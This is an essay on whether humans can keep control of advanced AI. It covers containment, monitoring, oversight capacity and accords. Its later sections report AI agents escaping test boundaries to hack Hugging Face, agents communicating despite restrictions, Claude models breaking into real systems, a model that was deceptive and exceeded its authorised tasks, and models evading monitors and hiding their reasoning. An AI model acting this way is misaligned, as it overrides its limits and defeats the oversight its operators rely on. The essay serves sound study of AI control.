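Huang's analogy is also hard to reconcile with his own standard. He told Fortune that the industry should accept "no incidents of cybersecurity" caused by AI, but cars and aircraft became safe through many incidents. The view of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is closer to the analogy. He told Vanity Fair that AI will do far more good than harm, and that people may have to put up with some major hacks and scams along the way.

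#### Web browsers

Huang's best comparison is with browsers, because it includes a specific mechanism. Visiting a website could once infect a computer with a virus. Browser makers responded by running each site in a sandbox, which prevents its code from reaching the rest of the computer. Huang thinks agents need the same treatment, and that stronger containment and monitoring would have prevented every incident so far.

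Nvidia sells a version of this, a platform it released on 28 September. One part, OpenShell, runs an agent in an isolated environment and limits which files, networks and passwords it can reach. The other, Sentry, monitors the agent from outside that environment, on separate hardware. Nvidia says Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. An Nvidia vice president said the platform "could have stopped" the Hugging Face breach in July if the laboratories had been using it, though there is no way to test that claim.

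Containment answers part of Wiener's argument. He worried that people would react too slowly, but here people set the boundary in advance and a fast machine enforces it, so no one has to react. Choosing the boundary is still difficult. A browser can deny a web page access to anyone's files because the page doesn't need them, but an agent that answers email or repairs software needs access to be useful, and it can do damage without leaving its compartment. Researchers also still find ways out of browser sandboxes, and browser makers still rush out fixes. Containment lowers the risk a good deal, but browser makers wouldn't say it puts browsers "completely in our control."

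### Control as something people must bring about

In early November Altman posted that people should always be in control of the future, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026). He opposed any future in which people merely perform tasks that AI systems choose to reward. In an interview on 18 November he said that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", though they differed on the risks and safeguards. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) adds that he thought people could hand over control accidentally or deliberately.

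Anyone who believed the ingenuity claim would have no reason to worry about such accidents. In these remarks, Altman says what he wants to happen, but he doesn't use any of the four arguments as a reason to expect it.

*Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem* (O'Shei, 2026), a blog post by a software teacher in Paris, calls Altman's position incoherent. O'Shei argues that AI already determines what gets rewarded, because programmers who refuse to use it lose out to colleagues who don't, and that OpenAI profits from this. "Incoherent" is too strong, since someone can consistently oppose a future that their own company is helping to bring nearer. But O'Shei describes a loss of control that no off switch would prevent, in which everyone is free to refuse AI but few can do so without losing out.

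In *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman, OpenAI proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI's reason is that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if developers align it perfectly (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is very nearly Wiener's condition that understanding must advance in step with performance. It also reverses the pace argument, because it would have people hold back the machines if they cannot speed up their own understanding enough.

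To measure how capable a model is, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which scores how well the model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*₁ to the first word that actually comes next, *p*₂ to the second, and so on for *N* words, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*), where *n* = *N*.

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower is better. Perplexity is a precise measure of capability, but two models with equal scores could differ greatly in how easily people can supervise them. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since it says that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify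 where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one did not.

Amodei had gone further in September, in an essay that gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which he thinks could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second is the Hugging Face attack, which he saw as a warning. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to seize the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that security experts doubted this was feasible.

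He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He immediately committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote, "I believe deeply in our ability to prevail". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and argued that the right choices could make the risks very small. He also expects AI to be among the best defences against badly built AI, which is a hopeful use of the partnership argument. He and Huang both think that people can build safeguards good enough to keep control, but they disagree about whether people will build them in time at the present speed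 of development. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. Huang says that nobody should go faster than they should, but he has not said how to tell what speed is too fast.

The other notable warning came from China in November, when Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not easily fit Trump's earlier claim that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, although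 a sceptic could reply that a country in second place has reason to encourage caution in the leader.

### Who gains from each view?

Nvidia makes most of the chips on which companies train and run AI, so a slowdown would cost it money. Huang suspects his critics of having "ulterior reasons", and Scribner reports that Huang suggested some of the alarm serves to drum up business for the cybersecurity industry. Nvidia entered that industry itself a few days later with its agent platform. Hong observes that both faster AI and defending against rogue agents sell Nvidia's chips.

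The laboratories may also benefit from the rules they propose. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public and has boasted of a possible market of $30 trillion. A leading company may benefit from a rule that preserves the current order, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage". OpenAI similarly wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

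Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant it as an accusation, but their calls for regulation could as easily be evidence that they are sincere, or that they don't expect it to bankrupt their own companies. Almost everyone with detailed knowledge of the systems has a financial stake in the outcome, which makes motives a poor guide here and is a good reason to prefer claims that outsiders can check.

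### Which predictions have dates?

Few of these statements include a date. One exception is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning in August that AI could surpass human intelligence and take control within ten years, though he thought timely regulation could prevent it.

| Prediction or target | Made | Check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence in four years | July 2023 | July 2027 | No agreed test of "solved" |
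| Harari: AI could take control within ten years | August 2026 | August 2036 | "Could", and conditional on regulation |
| Amodei: agent swarms could be capable of taking over the internet in 6 to 12 months | September 2026 | March to September 2027 | Nobody may ever let one try |
| Huang: 0 per cent chance that 2030 is the end of the world | September 2026 | End of 2030 | Survivors can only confirm it |

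Apart from OpenAI's target, Amodei's forecast has the earliest date, and he hedged it. He described a capability, so an absence of major attacks on the internet in September 2027 would not refute him, particularly if companies had heeded the warning. Evaluators could still test the forecast by measuring how many machines a swarm of agents can hijack on a large closed network. If the best agents of September 2027 do badly on that test, he was wrong about the date.

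Obama, Andreessen, LeCun, Ng and Trump gave no dates for their assurances that people will, or can, stay in control. Huang's "completely in our control" is about the present, so it can be tested now by checking whether people can notice, understand and stop what the systems are doing.

### Assurances and commitments

The policy debate often confuses predictions with promises. A doctor who predicts that a patient will recover and promises to visit every day can keep the promise even if the patient dies, or break it even if the patient recovers. "People will stay in control of AI" is a prediction, and events could prove it false. "We will have our systems audited" is a promise, which a company can keep or break whether or not people stay in control.

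The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September, is a set of commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

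1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against its breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

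This is a sensible arrangement for noticing and correcting problems, which is a large part of control. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though it allows that governments might later write its measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

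Outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies are keeping their promises. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Meeting those deadlines would show that the companies had hired auditors, but not that the auditors can tell when a model is getting out of control. The companies have promised to look for such problems but have not guaranteed that they will find them.

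OpenAI's November statement has the opposite weakness. The company says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, but the statement assigns hardly any duties. A rule that combined such a commitment with duties would specify which test result obliges a company to stop, and who besides the company sees the result. In his November essay, Amodei asks for legislation along these lines, with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits.

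Huang signed the Accord about two weeks before Fortune reported his remark that AI was completely in people's control. The remark is consistent with his signing if he meant that control exists because engineers and auditors keep working at it. In that case, he was predicting that companies will keep a voluntary promise while they compete with one another. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was also voluntary, and the team responsible for it lasted ten months.

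## Can people control machines that outperform them?

Huang's remark that AI is "completely in our control" is about the present, so people can check it against what AI systems did in 2026. As the examples of the chess engine and Wiener's bottle factory showed, a machine's skill alone doesn't determine whether people control it. Control depends on whether people can still notice, understand and stop what a machine does once it works better or faster than they do.

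### Directing experts and checking their work

People often direct others who are far better at the job than they are. A patient who could never perform surgery can choose the surgeon and refuse the operation. This works because the surgeon needs the patient's consent, courts punish negligence, and the patient can ask a second surgeon to check the first. AI developers can reproduce only some of these conditions. People can't sue a model, though they can sue the company that runs it. A second copy of the same model gives a poor second opinion because it is likely to make the same mistakes. AI may also work too fast for people to seek other advice, as they can when they hire a human expert.

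Checking work can also be much easier than doing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is correct. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was also hard to find and quick to check. Much of the work people give to AI agents is harder to check than these examples. A reviewer looking for security flaws in a program has to think about everything the program might do, and a reviewer who finds none may have missed some. A company that takes an AI system's advice on strategy may wait years to learn whether the advice was good.

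Where checking is hard, people can limit the machine's access or use other machines to help with the checking. The most complete case for control combines all these methods.

### Keeping capability from becoming power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, of Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of. They think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do not expect AI's effects to be small.

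Narayanan and Kapoor mainly distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think people would lose control only if those capabilities first gave AI systems a great deal of power, and that people can prevent this by restricting what the systems are allowed to do. They contrast this approach with trying to make AI systems so well aligned that people could safely let them become powerful.

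This is a better argument than most arguments for the ingenuity claim because it does not depend on a limit to what machines can do. It replaces the control step with the institutional claim that the people and organisations who use AI will keep deciding how much access it gets.

Narayanan and Kapoor add a version of the partnership argument, in which they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using it. They concede that a human chess player can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other tasks. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. The mathematical results of 2026 make it harder to believe that machines will far surpass people in only a few kinds of intellectual work, although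 mathematics, like chess, has answers that people can check.

They offer two predictions as tests: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Neither prediction has a date, and they admit it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as impatience. The prediction about persuasion matters for control because a system that could talk its operators into anything could persuade them to give it more access.

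#### Methods between two extremes

Having a person approve every action is one extreme form of control, and leaving all safety decisions to a well-aligned model is the other. Narayanan and Kapoor expect little from either. They think that a person who must approve everything will turn into a rubber stamp, or that the company employing them will lose business to a less careful competitor. They put more trust in methods such as these:

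- Auditors examine a system before its release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitors watch it in use and call a person when something looks wrong.
- Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a set threshold.
- Administrators give it only the access that its task requires.
- Designers make its actions reversible where they can.

Circuit breakers address Wiener's worry about time in the same way as the containment Huang recommends. Making actions reversible addresses it differently, by giving people more time to understand a problem before the harm becomes permanent.

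Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason companies adopt methods for controlling AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. They also expect organisations to try a system on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Their best example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

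The essay also gives a counterexample. Social media companies arguably neglected safety for years without losing business, because particular harms were hard to trace to their products. Military AI is a larger gap in the argument, and the essay explicitly excludes it. Wiener's most alarming example was a machine for fighting a nuclear war, and armed forces have strong reasons to hand fast decisions to machines.

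#### Critics and later versions

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, calls it "deeply wrong" to think that controlling AI needs no technical breakthroughs. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual effects that it will follow the pattern of earlier technologies, when those effects may be gradual only at first. This warning about extrapolation is fair, but it is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power, which depends on who grants access rather than on how gradually the economy changes. Even so, a sudden change would leave institutions less time to restrict access.

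Narayanan has since stated the main exception more plainly in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk given in July: the framework holds unless and until there is some discontinuity, for example through AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Narayanan took that possibility seriously but was not "losing sleep over it". The original essay also declined to predict what would follow the world it described. So neither the talk nor the essay makes the claim that human ingenuity will always keep pace with machines.

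### How much variety does a controller need?

One argument against lasting control comes from Ashby, who asked in 1952 whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. His textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) set out the law of requisite variety, which he summed up as "only variety can destroy variety". Variety here means the number of states or actions that someone can tell apart.

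Suppose that the pressure in a tank can rise above its target by 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units, and that an operator can release 0, 1 or 2 units. The operator can correct the first three rises exactly. The other three are too large, and the most uniform result the operator can achieve is to leave the pressure 3 units too high each time:

| Rise | Best release for a uniform result | Final error |
|---|---|---|
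| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |

Each valve setting exactly corrects only one rise, so three settings can correct at most three. More generally, suppose there are *D* possible disturbances and *R* possible responses, and that any given response turns different disturbances into different outcomes. Then even the best operator is left with at least *D*/*R* different outcomes, which here is 6/3 = 2. To hold the outcome at a single value, the operator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

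The law applies only to differences that affect the outcome people care about, and a machine may do a task in a million ways that are all acceptable. The law therefore doesn't imply that people cannot control a machine more complicated than they are, even if the machine always has more possible behaviours than they have responses.

The law also assumes that a response has different results for different disturbances. If the operator can vent the tank completely, the pressure falls to zero after any of the six rises, so one response deals with all of them. Turning off a computer is a similar response, but the computer then does no work, so people are reluctant to do it except in an emergency. Operators can also reduce the number of disturbances. A narrower inlet pipe that limits the rise to 2 units leaves only three cases, all of which the original valve can handle. Restricting an AI agent's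 access has the same effect. Operators can also add an automatic valve that can release up to 5 units, which supplies the missing responses.

The law does require that the operator be able to tell the cases apart. If a valve has all six settings but its gauge shows only "normal" or "high", the operator can choose only one setting for each reading, and so can correct at most two of the six rises exactly. People who have many ways to stop, restrict or correct an AI system are in the same position if their monitors do not show which one is needed.

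An opponent who adapts is more dangerous than an accident. If the six rises are equally likely, the original three-setting valve works half the time. If an opponent chooses the rise, they can always pick one of the three that the valve cannot correct, and the success rate drops from 50 per cent to zero. KataGo's developers had this problem when a new attacker was trained against each repair they made. Reliability in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence that a safeguard will withstand hackers, or an AI system whose training has rewarded it for getting past obstacles.

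### If machines speed up faster than reviewers

Wiener's condition that understanding should keep in step with performance can be turned into a simple model. Suppose that a company's machines produce some amount of work each month and that people can review all of it. From then on, output doubles every 6 months and the capacity for review doubles every 12. After *t* months, output is 2^(*t*/6) times its starting value and review capacity is 2^(*t*/12) times, so the share that people can review is

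2^(*t*/12) / 2^(*t*/6) = 2^(−*t*/12).

| Months | Output | Review capacity | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 per cent |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 50 per cent |
| 24 | 16 | 4 | 25 per cent |
| 36 | 64 | 8 | 12.5 per cent |

The two rates are illustrative, not estimates. The model shows how people can improve a great deal and still fall behind. After two years, the reviewers handle four times as much work as they did at the start, but they leave three quarters of the total unreviewed.

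A single improvement helps only for a while. If a new tool made everyone review four times as fast from month 24, they could again cover everything, but by month 48 the share they could review would be back to 25 per cent. To keep that share from falling, the company has to increase review capacity as fast as output grows, or slow its output.

A fall in the share of work that people review is less serious when errors are common and reversible. If 1 per cent of the work is faulty, a random sample of 1,000 items will almost certainly include a faulty one, however much work there is in total, and reviewers can then look for the cause. Sampling is little use for finding a single disastrous item among a million. A team that reviews a quarter of the million will miss that item three times out of four, unless it can tell in advance which items are dangerous.

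Better machines may also make fewer mistakes, which the model leaves out. In the example, the unreviewed work after two years is 12 times the original total. If the error rate has fallen by three quarters by then, there will still be three times as many unreviewed errors as there were total errors at the start.

#### What happened at one software company

Real figures for such a model are rare, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some from one company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews, from January 2024 to April 2026.

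| Measure | Early 2025 or before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39 per cent | about 21 per cent |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19 per cent | about 84 per cent |

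The number of reviewers per pull request roughly halved in a little over a year, which happens to be close to the illustrative rate above. Each reviewer took on about twice as many changes, mostly by approving them without comment. Multiplying the shares by the growth in volume shows that the number of changes with a written human comment still rose by about two thirds. People therefore did more substantive reviewing than before, though it covered a much smaller share of the code.

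The quality measures are reassuring but limited. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which adopted AI enthusiastically and had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

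So the company kept correcting its software while its employees closely reviewed less of it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that human approval would become a rubber stamp. If the automated reviewers are good, the result supports the pace argument, with machines supplying the extra capacity. Whether the employees could still explain what their software does is less clear, because nobody tested them on it.

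#### Elsewhere in software

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers, and finds a similar pattern among the heaviest users. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when each contributor has equal weight. For people who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Only about 50 per cent of these people's changes were reviewed in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so the difference comes partly from who they are and partly from what they now do.

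*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most changes made by people together with AI were closed without explicit review. Projects approved these changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little or no ownership of the code than when they came from core members. The pattern was reversed for changes people made alone. Newcomers using AI therefore got the least checking, though they were perhaps the most likely to make mistakes.

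Reviewers are also using AI to raise their capacity. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their reviews, and 25 per cent used it to decide which changes deserved attention. Many also edited or verified AI's comments. Using AI this way is the best hope for making the second rate in the model catch up with the first, but an AI reviewer similar to the AI author may overlook the same errors, and a person who asks AI where to look may not check the rest.

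### Finding flaws and fixing them

Review helps people stay in control only if somebody then fixes the faults it finds, and the evidence on repairs is mixed. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had reported no mass exploitation.

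In that case people used AI to find a serious danger and fixed it in time, as the pace argument predicts. But the danger was two critical flaws in software that most websites run, so it got exceptional attention. The thousands of lesser flaws that AI now finds get less. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) described a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

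That makes about 4 per cent fixed. The figure would look better if many of the reports were recent or if maintainers had fixed flaws without recording the repairs in the ledger, and an unrepaired flaw is not necessarily exploitable. But it suggests the kind of bottleneck the two-rate model describes, with repair in place of review. Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if somebody repairs it before an attacker finds it.

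In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. This is much better evidence of control than a promise to run tests, because a test revealed a fault and the company acted on the result at some commercial cost.

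OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The release is encouraging if OpenAI corrected the underlying fault, but less so if it only removed the signs that the tests could detect. Some systems behave differently when they detect a test, so a pass after an earlier failure is weaker evidence than the failure was.

### The incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on organisations deciding what access their AI systems have. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during a test, which their developers had not intended, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that the agents were trying to find out how the test would be graded. Later reports revealed other incidents, including agents that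 communicated with one another despite restrictions.

The damage was limited. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the agents had reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. This supports Huang's view that better containment and monitoring would have been enough. But researchers cited in *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (International Business Times, 2026) said the warning signs had begun about two months earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs of unauthorised behaviour.

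A rough calculation shows how much depends on the operators' response to an alarm. Suppose that monitors catch 99 per cent of agents' attempts to leave their boundary, and that 300 agents make one attempt each, independently and one after another. If the operators block each attempt they catch but let the test continue, the chance that at least one agent gets out is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If they halt the whole test at the first alarm, an agent gets out only if the monitors miss the first attempt, and the chance of that is 1 per cent. Halting the test is disruptive, however, especially when most alarms are false, so people under pressure to finish have a reason to carry on.

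Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

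During a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, agents took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. The institute reported this in August and paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October the institute was ready to resume most of its work.

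Aviation learned from its accidents in roughly the same way, though much more slowly. But within a few months of one another, organisations that specialise in testing dangerous AI all made serious mistakes about what their systems could reach. By the definition of control used here, which includes stopping a machine in time, AI was not "completely in our control" on those occasions.

#### Whose failure was it?

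Some commentators think that talk of "rogue" agents misdescribes what happened. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour will overlook management's decisions and the environment the company designed. They list inquiries into the Hugging Face breach by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Their point about responsibility is good, because managers decide how to connect a test and how to respond to an alarm. But it gives limited reassurance about control, since a company can be fully to blame for an accident it could not stop.

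Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra's objection in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026) is more philosophical. They argue that fear of rogue AI combines two incompatible ideas: an intelligence general enough to outmanoeuvre everyone, and one that carries out a command literally, however absurd the result. People who keep meeting unexpected obstacles can step back and ask whether their plan makes sense. Archer and Suhendra think that language models only extend a story somebody else has begun, and that the recent incidents show the limits of the models' generality.

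This is a reserved-ability argument, with reflection as the ability that people keep. It fits Anthropic's finding fairly well, since a person who noticed that the supposed simulation was real would probably have stopped. But it is unclear why an intelligence must question its goals to be good at hacking, and the models that broke into real systems evidently did not need to. If machines cannot question a plan as people can, there is more reason to worry about what they do with a bad one. Archer and Suhendra accept that such systems still pose risks.

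Kapoor and Narayanan describe their view of the incidents as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Many in the AI safety community see the breaches mainly as an alignment crisis that will worsen as agents learn to reason covertly. The essay's original remedy was mainly to restrict access and strengthen the systems that agents might attack. The two approaches are compatible, and the case for relying on access restrictions alone is weaker after a summer in which several organisations wrongly believed they had restricted access.

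### Are the machines becoming harder to monitor?

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and developers often use a second AI system to monitor both the reasoning and the actions. The monitor may detect that an agent is planning something forbidden before the agent does it. It also helps with the problem of speed, because it can respond while the people in charge are asleep. Its usefulness depends on whether the agent writes out its reasoning and whether that reasoning reflects what the agent will do.

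In May 2026 AISI published a report on how oversight could weaken as AI systems improve. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* is the institute's summary of the report, which draws on 25 interviews with experts and covers checks before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. The institute has since measured some of the properties it was worried about while testing new models. It published the results on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

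The institute found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated tests with weak containment, researchers told models to escape, and recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the models were following instructions, the results show what they can do but not how often they would try to escape unprompted. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

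This is some of the most direct evidence on the pace argument, because the institute measured how well people can watch the machines rather than how well the machines perform. The trend is unfavourable. It also makes calling the July breach stoppable less reassuring, since a less noisy attack by agents that reveal less of their reasoning would be harder to stop with the same monitors. The finding damages only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because access limits and circuit breakers do not depend on visible reasoning in the same way, but monitoring is supposed to catch what those safeguards miss.

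The May report had warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode "without effective intervention", which implied that developers might be able to prevent it. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.
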